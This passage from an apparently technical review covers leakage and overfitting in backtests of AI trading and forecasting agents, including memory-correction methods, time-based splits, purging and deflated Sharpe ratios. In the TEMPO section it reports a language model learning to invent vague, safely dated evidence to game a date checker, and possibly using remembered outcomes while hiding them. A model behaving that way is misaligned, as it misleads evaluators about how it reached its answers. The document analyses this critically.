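Suppose that the model scores "buy" 0.5 higher than "sell" when it sees the data, which gives "buy" a probability of 62% if these are the only options. From memory alone, the gap is 2 and the probability is 88%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrected gap is $1.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.25$, and the probability of buying falls to 44%. The model had leaned towards buying because it remembered the rise, while the data on their own pointed slightly towards selling.

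For this to work, the second prompt has to bring out as much memory as possible, so an optimiser searches for the instruction that best recovers the direction of share prices from 2005 to 2015. $\alpha$ also has to vary, since a model may be confident about Nvidia on every date simply because it rates the company highly, and that rating may be legitimate. FinCAD therefore subtracts more when the model's confidence varies a lot between dates and is higher than usual on the given date. It sets $\alpha$ to zero when confidence is no higher than usual.

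Li, Wang and Ma tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large companies. The largest correction reduced one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67.1%. In 2025, after the models' cutoffs, the average Sharpe ratios of the three larger models stayed within 0.10 of their uncorrected values. On general reasoning tests, four of the five models lost at most 1.7 points on average.

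Removing memory should lower past returns, but a correction that merely confused the model could lower them too. The stable results for 2025 are only partly reassuring, because the correction is designed to weaken when the model has nothing to recall. A better sign is that, when eleven models were ranked by Sharpe ratio, the correlation between their 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings rose from 0.779 to 0.846 with the correction. This is an improvement, though a small one for eleven models.

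The second prompt roughly doubles the computation per generated token, and the builder needs the model's raw scores, which in practice means open weights.

Merchant and Levy get the correction from two small helper models instead. One, $p$, trains on the material to be forgotten and the other, $q$, on material to be kept. The large model's scores then become

$$s = s_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(s_q - s_p)$$

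The method lowers the probability of a token when only the first helper gives it a high probability, and leaves the token's score unchanged when both helpers give it the same probability. A variant forbids the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the helpers.

Merchant and Levy used this method to make Gemma 3 27B forget half of a set of company takeovers it had memorised. When asked to suggest takeover targets, the model named those deals significantly less often, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. In a second experiment, they asked the model to pick airline stocks. The helper for forgetting had trained on reports about Southwest and United from 2014 to 2016, and the other helper had trained on reports from 2022 to 2024. The model's outdated preferences became weaker.

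Both experiments differ from a replay. The first removed a known list of facts, whereas a builder wants to remove everything after a date, including facts that nobody thought to list. The second removed old information in favour of new, which is the reverse of a backtest. With two helpers of 4 billion parameters beside a model of 27 billion, the method adds only about 30% to the computation for each token. Merchant and Levy also got good results with simple word-sequence statistics, which take almost no computation. The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to formatting. If a helper predicts a bullet point where the large model is about to write a company's name, the difference between the helpers is mostly noise.

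### Checking the claims

TimeSPEC, the claim-checking system described earlier for search results, also checks claims the model recalls from memory, because it checks every claim in a draft, whatever its source. Zhang, Chen and Stadie compared TimeSPEC with a plain instruction to use only earlier information, using the same Qwen model on three tasks. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Score, instruction only | Score, TimeSPEC | Leaked share of reasoning, instruction only | Leaked share, TimeSPEC |
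|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 | 0.613 | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Predicting basketball salaries | 0.635 | 0.695 | 58.5% | 12.8% |
| Predicting Supreme Court decisions | 0.815 | 0.818 | 11.7% | 5.9% |

The pattern is plausible because legitimate evidence, such as old precedents for a court's decision or earlier contracts for a salary, can replace what the check removes. By contrast, as Zhang, Chen and Stadie note, the stock returns depended on a pandemic that no forecaster could have foreseen on 1 December 2019.

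Zhang, Chen and Stadie describe the 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have produced at the time. It may be too high, because an eighth of the reasoning still came from later information, which could account for part of the margin over the 0.5 that a random ranking scores on average. The model that turns the approved claims into a forecast also still contains information about the pandemic, and this may affect which claims it stresses. The researchers acknowledge that their method blocks this information without removing it.

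### Penalising later evidence during training

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, try to train the habit into the model. For each question the model writes twelve answers, each with a dated list of evidence, a line of reasoning and a prediction. A second language model checks whether the dates are plausible and corrects those that are not. If any of the twelve answers contains a claim from after the cutoff, the reward for every answer in the group depends almost entirely on its number $n$ of such claims:

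$$r = e^{-0.5\,n}$$

One late claim reduces the reward from 1 to 0.61. The reward depends on accuracy only when all twelve answers are free of late claims. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing one, this is true of $0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$ of groups, so the model has a strong incentive to eliminate the last few late claims.

The stock-ranking task again covers the start of the pandemic. The control row gives the untrained models' results on returns from February and March 2026, which they could not have memorized.

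| Method | Late claims, Qwen3-30B | Score, Qwen3-30B | Late claims, Qwen3.5-35B | Score, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.4% | 0.584 | 12.7% | 0.690 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.7% | 0.517 | 1.5% | 0.590 |
| TEMPO | 2.5% | 0.625 | 2.4% | 0.630 |
| Control, instruction only | 0.7% | 0.476 | 0.2% | 0.497 |

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the trained models predict these returns from valid earlier evidence, since they mention few later facts and still beat the control. But the results would look the same if the models had learned to use their memory of later events without mentioning it. Qwen3-30B's score on these returns, which supposedly nobody could have foreseen, even rose as it stopped mentioning later facts.

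Once the evidence looks clean, the reward depends on matching what happened, so a model that recalls the outcome and justifies it with older facts scores as well as one that works it out. Zhang and Stadie prove, under certain assumptions, that training reduces the number of late claims, but the proof covers only the claims that the checker counts. The checker reads the evidence list, treats undated items as clean, and judges whether a date is plausible, not whether the claim is true.

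With an early version of the reward, the model learned within 50 training steps to invent vague evidence with safe dates. The final version also rewards longer reasoning, at least eight pieces of evidence, and citing them. This makes vague lists less rewarding but still does not test whether the evidence is true.

In one published example, the trained model was asked to predict the basketball player Patty Mills's next salary and answered $6 million, within 1% of the real figure. Its evidence listed his average as 8.3 points per game, but he had averaged 10.8. The model may have reached a nearly exact answer from wrong statistics because it remembered the salary, but it could also have been lucky. The untrained model answered $11 million, so the salary was evidently not easy to recall.

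Late claims are also a poor measure of use because a model can cite later "facts" that do nothing for its predictions. Training reduced Qwen3-30B's late claims from 37.2% to 1.7% on Zhang and Stadie's validation questions about stocks, but its score barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.495.

The penalty therefore clearly removes most mentions of leaked knowledge, but there is no good evidence that it stops the model from using that knowledge. In the GPT-5 experiment in the previous section, an instruction removed nearly all of the model's claims of prior knowledge but lowered its accuracy by only one point, which suggests that a model can keep using knowledge it no longer mentions. A direct test would compare the model with and without TEMPO training on events after both versions' cutoffs. If TEMPO had taught better reasoning, its gain should persist on those events. Zhang and Stadie's control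 used only models without TEMPO training, so it doesn't test this.

### Choosing for training and for evaluation

Like any other leak, leftover memory does more harm in training than in a one-off evaluation. The time and computation a method needs also matter more in training. TimeSPEC needs about ten searches and at least three calls to a language model per forecast. A single pass through an environment the size of Afifi and colleagues', with 2,113 training questions and twelve attempts at each, would take about 250,000 searches. TEMPO takes about six to eight hours to train per model on the stock and salary tasks and adds no computation to each forecast afterwards, but it requires open weights and training questions with exact cutoff dates.

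For price data, masking names and dates has so little downside that it makes sense as a default, along with the reshuffled codes and translated tools that Zhu and colleagues used. Forecasting questions have to keep the names, so the only ways to avoid the problem altogether are to use a model from before the events or questions from after the model's release. A builder who uses one of the other corrections should repeat the comparison of errors before and after the knowledge cutoff with the correction applied. If the error still jumps at the cutoff, the agent is still using what it remembers.

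## Splitting the record in time and training without memorising it

Masking names or using an older model deals with what a model memorised before it entered the environment. A policy can also memorise the record during training. Even a small network that starts from random weights and reads a clean table can do this, because it goes through the same dates repeatedly and collects the reward for each.

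### How a policy learns the dates

In Gort and colleagues' trading environment, each observation contains the current prices of ten cryptocurrencies. The same ten prices almost never occur together twice, so they identify a five-minute step about as well as a timestamp would. The prices that follow are the same in every episode. If buying at that step was profitable once, it always will be, and training makes the policy more likely to buy when it sees those prices. After enough passes, the policy may amount to a list of what to do at each step. Training does not favour a general rule over this list if both lead to the same trades, because they earn the same reward.

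A policy can memorise its training data without recognising single days. Take the earlier example of an asset that moves up or down by 1% a day at random. Suppose the features separate 250 days into only 25 groups of ten, and the policy learns the better direction for each group. In ten coin tosses, the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average, so the policy is right on about 62% of its training days. This gives it a Sharpe ratio of about 4, even though the asset is unpredictable. A policy that recognises every day is always right in training and multiplies its capital by twelve, the same gain as from the wrong row number. In a new year, both policies are right about half the time.

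The replacement test misses this fault, just as it misses what a language model remembers.

Researchers met the same problem earlier with Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The games were deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by repeating a fixed sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. The usual remedy is to randomly replace the agent's new action with its previous one, typically with a 25% chance at each step. The game then plays out differently each time, so a memorised sequence soon fails.

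This remedy is much weaker in a replay. A repeated action changes the agent's cash and holdings but not the next row of prices, so a policy that infers the date from the prices can correct its position one step later.

### Varying the recorded path

A builder has to vary the data instead, and every way of doing so distorts something.

Starting each episode on a random date stops the policy from using the step number to tell the date, and it varies the holdings the policy has on each date. But every day is still followed by the same next day. The days also get unequal weight. In a record of 1,000 days with episodes of 250, the first day appears in one of the 751 possible episodes and day 500 appears in 250.

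Training on more years or more assets makes it harder for a policy to memorise dates and more useful for it to learn a general rule. But older years may come from a market with different rules and fees, and assets that move together add less information than independent ones. If every pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.3, the average return of 500 stocks fluctuates as much as the average of 3.3 independent stocks. A policy that bets on the direction of the whole market therefore gets close to a single example from one crash, even with data on 500 stocks.

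Resampling creates new histories from old ones. The builder cuts the daily returns into blocks of, say, 20 days, draws blocks at random, and joins them into a new path, using the same dates for all assets so that the assets still move together. This preserves patterns that last a few days but destroys anything much longer than a block, such as a six-month slump. It also creates an artificial break wherever two blocks join. The policy can still memorise what happens inside a block.

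A builder can fit a statistical model to the record and use it to generate as many synthetic histories as they want. The agent can't memorise a path it sees only once, but it learns the market the model describes. If the model draws each day's return independently from a bell curve, severe crashes almost never happen, and the agent may learn to take far too much risk. Both the resampled blocks and the fitted model must use only data from the training period, or they carry later information into training.

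A historical event such as an election happens only once and can't be resampled. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding counterfactual events so that a language model has to rely on search and reasoning. The builder would then also have to invent search results consistent with those events.

Two easier precautions are to replace price levels with recent returns, which makes dates harder to recognise, and to train for fewer passes, which leaves less time to memorise them. The agent that Gort and colleagues selected trained for 45,000 steps, about three passes through the data in each of its training sets. After training, one can check for memorisation by running the frozen policy on paths resampled from its training period. If it earned 30% on the original path and nothing on resampled paths with the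 same short-term patterns, it probably learned the dates, although a rule that depends on long trends would also fail this check.

### Why random splits fail

None of these remedies guarantees that the policy learns a general rule, so the builder still needs to test it on data it has never seen. In machine learning, people often do this with cross-validation. They shuffle the examples, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. This method assumes that the examples are independent, but neighbouring days in a record are not.

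Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, shows how badly this can go wrong with a series of 3,000 random returns. At each step, a simple model uses four moving averages of past returns to predict the sum of the next 20 returns. It finds the training step with the most similar averages and copies that step's outcome. Since the returns are random, the true correlation between prediction and outcome is zero.

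| How Li split the data | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, five parts | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five consecutive blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five consecutive blocks with gaps of 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward, testing on the second half | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% held out | 0.044 | 0.028 |

The outcomes of two neighbouring steps share 19 of their 20 returns. After shuffling, 96% of test steps have at least one direct neighbour in the training data. Neighbours also have similar moving averages, so the model often matches a test step to a neighbour and copies an outcome that is nearly correct. When Li removed the ten nearest steps on each side of every test step, the correlation fell to 0.012.

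Shuffling individual days also breaks up the consecutive days that a reinforcement learning episode needs. A builder could shuffle whole episodes instead, but the same leak returns if the episodes overlap in time.

### Walk-forward testing, purging and the embargo

Walk-forward testing imitates how somebody would have used the agent at the time. With ten years of daily data, from 2016 to 2025, it could work as follows:

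1. Train on 2016 to 2020, and choose all settings using those years only.
2. Freeze the policy and run it on 2021, starting with cash and no holdings.
3. Add 2021 to the training data, train again, and run the new policy on 2022.
4. Continue to 2025, then join the five test years into one series of returns.

A rolling version also drops the oldest data at each step. *The GT-Score* (Sheppert, 2026) trains on four years, validates on the next two, and moves both windows forward by one year, which gives nine splits with validation periods from 2014 to 2024. Neighbouring validation windows share a year, so the nine results are not fully independent.

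If outcomes take time, splitting the record at New Year can still leak test data into training. Suppose the reward for each trade is the return over the next 20 trading days. The outcome of a trade on 4 December 2020 then runs to 5 January 2021, which is in the test period. Purging removes every training item whose outcome window overlaps the test period, which here means dropping the 19 trading days from 4 to 31 December 2020.

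Some builders also train on data from after the test period, to use more of the record. If 2021 is the test period and 2022 is in the training data, purging must also remove the trading days from 3 to 28 January 2022, because the last test outcome runs to 31 January. An embargo then extends this gap, because features from just after the test period still contain prices from the test, and markets that were turbulent in December are often still turbulent in February. With an embargo of 20 further trading days, training resumes on 1 March 2022. Li recommends a total gap equal to the outcome window plus two to three times the period over which the features or errors stay correlated.

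Papers use the terms "purging" and "embargo" differently. Sheppert leaves 30 days between training and validation and calls this an embargo, although the gap comes before the test and serves the same purpose as purging.

An agent's own state can also carry over from the training period into the test period. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) warns that careless splits overstate the performance of strategies whose results depend on positions they already hold. It leaves a gap before every test window and rejects any strategy that fails catastrophically in one window, even if it passed most of the others.

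The data used to choose settings should be separate from the data used to measure performance. *KellyBoost* (2026), which presents a method for building portfolios, selects settings on data from February 2003 to December 2012. For each test row in that period, it leaves out of training the earlier rows whose outcomes overlap the test row, and the 60 rows after it. It then freezes the settings, so that later results can't influence them, and measures performance once, from January 2013 to July 2026. During this second period, it refits the model every 21 trading days on outcomes already known by then.

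### Combinatorial splits

Walk-forward testing follows a single path through history. Gort and colleagues object that a validation period with a strong upward trend may say little about other markets. Combinatorial splits test the agent on more of the record. The builder divides the data into $N$ blocks, holds out every possible set of $k$ blocks in turn, and trains on the rest. With five blocks taken two at a time, there are

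$$\binom{5}{2} = \frac{5 \times 4}{2} = 10$$

splits. If the blocks are 2016–17, 2018–19, 2020–21, 2022–23 and 2024–25, one split tests on 2018–19 and 2022–23 and trains on the other three, with purging and an embargo at every boundary. The three training blocks have to be separate episodes. Otherwise the last day of 2017 leads straight to the first day of 2020, and the agent collects two years of price changes as one reward.

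Each block is a test block in four of the ten splits, so the builder can assemble four complete test histories from 2016 to 2025. The results for each block come from agents that did not train on that block. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) holds out eight of ten blocks at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 histories, with 21 days each for purging and the embargo. The histories help show how much results vary, but they all come from the same years, so even 36 histories that include the 2020 crash provide no evidence about how an agent would perform in a different crash.

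Only one of the ten splits in the example, the one that tests on the last two blocks, has all its training data before its test data. Li proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest training set as a share of the record, $\beta$ the share of the record that is tested, and $\Lambda$ the largest share that any split uses for training from after its earliest test point. Then

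$$\alpha + \beta \leq 1 + \Lambda$$

If the tests cover half the record, the earliest test point is at or before the halfway mark, so at most half the record precedes it, and any further training data must come from after that point. The walk-forward example reaches the limit, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\Lambda = 0$. Ordinary five-part cross-validation has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, which raises $\Lambda$ to $0.8$.

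Under Li's assumptions, the harm from training on later data depends on how close that data is to the test period, not on how much of it there is, which is why the consecutive blocks in the noise experiment did so well. An embargo works when market data soon becomes unrelated to earlier data, but an agent trained on 2022 to 2025 has still seen how markets behaved after 2021. Testing it on 2021 shows whether this kind of agent could have fitted that year, but not whether anyone could have earned those returns at the time. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), which removes five days on each side of its test blocks, acknowledges the same drawback.

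Walk-forward testing has a drawback too. Its early agents have little training data, so the average score tends to understate what an agent trained on the full record could do. Li adds that this favours simple models, which need less data.

There is little evidence on which method chooses better agents. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison on synthetic data that found combinatorial purged splits better at limiting overfitting. Gort and colleagues compared the methods on real prices from 1 May to 27 June 2022, when the cryptocurrency market crashed twice. The agent chosen with combinatorial splits lost 35.0%, while those chosen with walk-forward testing and five-part cross-validation lost 49.4% and 55.5%. Holding equal amounts of all ten currencies lost 47.8%.

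The test covers only one short period, and two other learning algorithms, apparently tuned with the same combinatorial splits, lost about 59%. The test also had a leak. All the agents sold everything when an index of market volatility passed a threshold. Gort and colleagues set that threshold to the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, which a trader on 1 May could not have known. The leak affected every agent, so it does not obviously favour the combinatorial method, but it makes the returns unreliable.

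In reinforcement learning, the choice of splitting method often depends on how much computing it needs. With ten splits and the 50 sets of settings that Gort and colleagues tried, a builder has to train 500 agents. That is feasible for a small trading network but rarely for a language model. A reasonable compromise is to use purged or combinatorial splits to compare settings on the earlier years, and a walk-forward test on later years to estimate performance. Gort and colleagues also use their splits to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting.

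### Training on resolved questions

An embargo gives little protection when the agent is a language model that forecasts events. The influence of a price pattern may fade within weeks, but a model that learns who won the November 2024 election can use that fact in any question about 2024, however long the embargo. Every training question must therefore have resolved before the first test forecast. This is purging, with an outcome window that runs from each question's forecast date to its resolution.

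Turtel, Franklin and colleagues follow this rule in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. The forecasts for the 1,265 test questions are all dated after the last training question resolved. They also applied the deadline rule described earlier to the test questions, and removed those whose headlines another model flagged as containing information from after the forecast date.

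The average squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding about 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts lowered it to 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices were far better, at 0.151. Even so, the model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets in a simulation where it bet one share on every question. Almost all the profit came from questions the market put between 40% and 60%. The simulation charged one cent per bet for fees and price movements, and a trader might not have been able to make larger bets at those prices.

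In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues use a weaker rule. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and tested it on forecasts from 1 February onward. They call this strict separation in time, but they split by forecast date, and their questions take from days to several weeks to resolve. A training question from late January may have resolved in mid-February, after the test period had begun. If forecasts were spread evenly and took three weeks to resolve, this would affect about a tenth of the training questions.

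A second gap in the design is that Qwen3 may have already known some outcomes from the first months of the test. Turtel and colleagues state that all training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and its developers released it only in April 2025.

Neither flaw is likely to explain the whole gain. The squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated ones. The model would have had the same memory from pretraining before it was trained on the forecasting questions. Dropping the training questions that resolved after 31 January and starting the test in May would show whether the flaws contributed to the gain. The study had no validation set and did not choose among models by their scores, which counts in its favour.

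Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, were more careful about Qwen3. They trained their model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions generated from news up to April 2025, the month of Qwen3's release, and tested it on 302 questions from May to August. They took the test questions from different news outlets and did not look at the test results until the end. OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion parameters, had a better probability score than gpt-oss-120b on these questions, but gpt-oss-120b did clearly better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

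However, their validation questions all came from July 2025, in the middle of the test period. They used these questions to choose the reward and the search method, so those choices could in principle suit that summer's events. With only 207 questions and a few broad choices, the effect is probably small. A validation set from March and April would have avoided this doubt.

The same study also shows that leaks in the training questions can hurt a model's performance on a clean test. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Chandak and colleagues suggest that it learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. On a test set with the same leak, the model would probably have looked like an excellent forecaster.

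*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) did not split training and validation questions by time. Levy trained small Qwen models in a single pass through 512 Polymarket questions and used the last 128 as the validation set, so the models had never seen a validation question before forecasting it. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not splitting by time but writes that, in later experience, such a split does not affect results. The note gives no figures for this.

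Levy's set-up is also a poor guide to other cases because it rewarded forecasts for being close to the current market price, not for predicting what eventually happened. If Levy collected all the prices at about the same time, no training question could reveal a later outcome. Similar questions are the greater risk, since a model trained on the price of "ceasefire broken by 11 July" could use it to estimate the price of the same question with a deadline a week later. A split by date could still put one of these questions in the training set and the other in the test set, which keeping all questions about one event on the same side of the split would prevent.

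### The order of the training questions

Even with a clean test, Paleka and colleagues point out, questions that come early in training can reveal the answers to later ones, because each update stores something about an event in the model's weights. Suppose the model trains on who won an election and then on who won a party's primary, the earlier vote that chose its candidate. The winner of the election must have won a primary, so the model can earn reward on the second question by remembering the answer to the first.

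Sorting the questions by the date they resolved removes this problem but creates another. Suppose a question asked in January is about an election in November. The model reaches that question after it has already trained on the primary and everything else that resolved before the election. It is meant to forecast ten months ahead, but it has knowledge from a few days before the vote. Paleka and colleagues conclude that sorting this way teaches only short-range forecasting. Sorting by the date the questions were asked is no better, because the January question would teach the model November's result before it reaches the questions from February.

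A faithful simulation would have the model answer in January, store the answer, and update the weights only when the replay reaches November. By then the model would have changed, and the usual training methods work best on answers from the current version. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a way to penalise memorisation directly, but do not propose one.

In theory, repeating questions makes the problem worse, because on a second pass the model has already received rewards for the same question and every later one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore showed each question only once, in date order, and report that further passes cause severe overfitting because the model "learns the future". Lee and colleagues warn that after many passes a model may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. Such forecasts may also have causes other than memorisation. In Turtel and colleagues' single-pass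 experiments, 39% of one model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, which they attribute to the way the training method rescaled the rewards.

Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, and they trained their final model, OpenForecaster, on five passes through shuffled questions. They give no figures for the comparison, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues give none for repeated passes, so the disagreement is hard to judge. The type of question may explain it, because a single reward on a yes-or-no question reveals the outcome. OpenForecaster mostly had to name a person or a place, and if all eight of its attempts at a question were wrong, it learned little about the right answer.

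Their result also provides little evidence about long-range forecasting. OpenForecaster's training questions came with news from up to a month before the event resolved, so training in date order could shorten the forecasting range by only a few weeks. If a model is meant to forecast a year ahead, sorting its training questions by date could still remove most of that range.

The order of training doesn't invalidate the test, as long as every training outcome was known before the first test forecast. But a test that starts the day after the last training outcome mostly measures forecasts made with fresh knowledge. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually from May to August for both the trained and untrained models. A narrow training period adds to the problem. Lee and colleagues note that a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may do badly in a downturn. A builder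 who needs forecasts six months ahead should therefore also test on events at least six months after the last training outcome, without giving the model any news from the time in between.

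## Correcting the best score for the number of attempts

A test on later data gives a fair score for one agent, but builders rarely test only one. Gort and colleagues compared 50 sets of settings, and a team that tunes a language model may try dozens of prompts as well. If the team keeps whichever agent did best on the test years, that agent's score is partly luck, even if none of the tests had a leak. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues point out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that holding data out does not solve this, because a held-out score does not account for how many candidates were tested.

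### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its measured ratio will still differ from zero. The average of $T$ daily returns has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns. Dividing by $\sigma$ and multiplying by $\sqrt{252}$ gives the standard error of the annualised ratio:

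$$\sqrt{\frac{252}{T}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}$$

where $y$ is the length of the record in years. Over one year, the ratios of worthless strategies therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and about one in six is above 1.

A builder who tries $N$ independent strategies of this kind and keeps the best is keeping the largest of $N$ random draws. Its expected value is approximately

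$$E[\max{}_N] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,z_N + \gamma\,z_{Ne}\bigr]$$

Here $z_m$ is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/m$, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\gamma$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The brackets hold a weighted average of the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds ($z_N$) and the higher level that one draw in $2.7N$ exceeds ($z_{Ne}$).

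For 50 strategies the two levels are 2.05 and 2.44, so on one year of data the best ratio should be about

$$0.423 \times 2.05 + 0.577 \times 2.44 \approx 2.28$$

On five years of data, the expected best ratio is $2.28/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.02$. The last column of the table gives the record length at which it falls to 1.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio, one year | Expected best ratio, five years | Years needed |
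|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 1.02 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

Short records inflate the best ratio more than extra attempts do. Going from 50 strategies to 1,000 adds less than 1 to the best one-year ratio, but on three months of data, the best of 50 worthless strategies should have a ratio of about 4.6.

Bailey and colleagues tried this on a random series of 1,000 daily prices, or about four years of data. They searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades once a month, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which it sells, and whether it bets on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1% according to a standard test. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, ran a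 similar search on 400 days of a random walk. Their best rule scored 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the next 400. Its average score on 2,000 other random walks was close to zero.

On average, a rule chosen this way earns nothing afterwards, and Bailey and colleagues show that it can even lose money. When they gave every simulated price path the same overall average return, the paths that did best in the first half did worst in the second. The constraint guarantees this, but they got a similar result with paths that tend to drift back to a long-run level. They conclude that a good overfitted backtest is a sign of future losses, though this holds only where gains tend to reverse. They found no such reversal in plain random walks.

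### The minimum backtest length

The last column of the table comes from turning the formula around. A builder chooses a ratio $S$ that worthless strategies should not be expected to reach, sets the expected maximum equal to $S$, and solves for $y$:

$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,z_N + \gamma\,z_{Ne}}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}$$

Bailey and colleagues call this the minimum backtest length. With $S = 1$, two years of data allow about 7 independent attempts and five years allow about 45. The simple bound on the right is more cautious and gives 7.6 years for 45 attempts.

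Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who goes beyond 45 attempts on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. This is too strong. At exactly 45 attempts, the best ratio is above 1 about 44% of the time, and the probability rises only gradually with more attempts. The minimum record length still gives little protection, because a builder who respects it can have about a 44% chance of finding a worthless strategy with a ratio above 1. Bailey and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition. It is most useful before the work starts, for deciding how many ideas a record can support.

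### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Once the search is over, the builder needs to judge the winner. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a test that allows for both the number of attempts and returns that do not follow a bell curve. It first calculates the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

$$S_0 = \sqrt{V}\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,z_N + \gamma\,z_{Ne}\bigr]$$

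This is the earlier formula with $1/\sqrt{y}$ replaced by $\sqrt{V}$, the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The test then asks how far the winner's ratio $S$ is above $S_0$, measured in standard errors:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(S - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g\,S + \frac{k-1}{4}\,S^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. $T$ is the number of returns, so a longer record makes the same gap more convincing. The square root in the denominator corrects the standard error for the shape of the returns. $g$ is their skewness, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and $k$ is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme days are. A bell curve has $g = 0$ and $k = 3$.

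Suppose a builder has tried 100 agents on 1,250 daily returns. The best has an annualised ratio of 1.5, and the ratios of all 100 have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is 2.53, so $S_0$ is $0.5 \times 2.53 = 1.265$ a year. Both ratios have to be converted to daily values by dividing by $\sqrt{252}$, which gives 0.0945 and 0.0797. With normally distributed returns,

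$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(0.0945 - 0.0797) \times \sqrt{1249}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5 \times 0.0945^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.52) \approx 0.70$$

If the builder had tried only this one agent, $S_0$ would be zero and the formula would give 0.9996. With 1,000 trials and the same spread, the formula would give 0.39.

Failing to convert the ratios to daily values is a common mistake. The documentation for fynance's Python function *deflated_sharpe_ratio* warns that an annualised ratio pushes the result to about 1. In this example, leaving both ratios in annual terms would raise the result from 0.70 to more than 0.9999.

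The shape of the return distribution matters much less here. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the result would be 0.69. The formula assumes that returns are independent from day to day, but real markets have calm and turbulent periods. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that accounts for these periods.

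The 0.70 is not the probability that the agent has skill. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists a similar mistake among five common errors, confusing a p-value with the probability that an investment works. A p-value is the probability that a worthless strategy would do at least this well. The 0.70 also doesn't mean that luck produces such a winner 30% of the time. If all 100 agents were worthless and their Sharpe ratios scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best would reach 1.5 in about 13% of searches.

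The difference arises because the deflated ratio tests whether the agent's true ratio is above 1.265 rather than above zero. A winner whose measured ratio is exactly 1.265, the value expected from luck alone, gets a deflated ratio of 0.5. To get 0.95 in this example, the winner would need a measured ratio of about 2.0, which the best of 100 agents with no skill would reach in only about 0.3% of searches. Requiring 0.95 is therefore much stricter than limiting false discoveries to 5%, and it will reject some agents that have real skill.

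### Haircuts and resampling

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, offer a simpler correction for cases where only the final ratio is available. They convert the Sharpe ratio into a p-value $p$, adjust it for $N$ independent tests, and convert the result back into a ratio:

$$p_N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Harvey and Liu give the example of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns, which gives a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15. A strategy tested only once would have that p-value if its Sharpe ratio were 0.32. Harvey and Liu call the reduction in the ratio, almost 60% in this case, a haircut.

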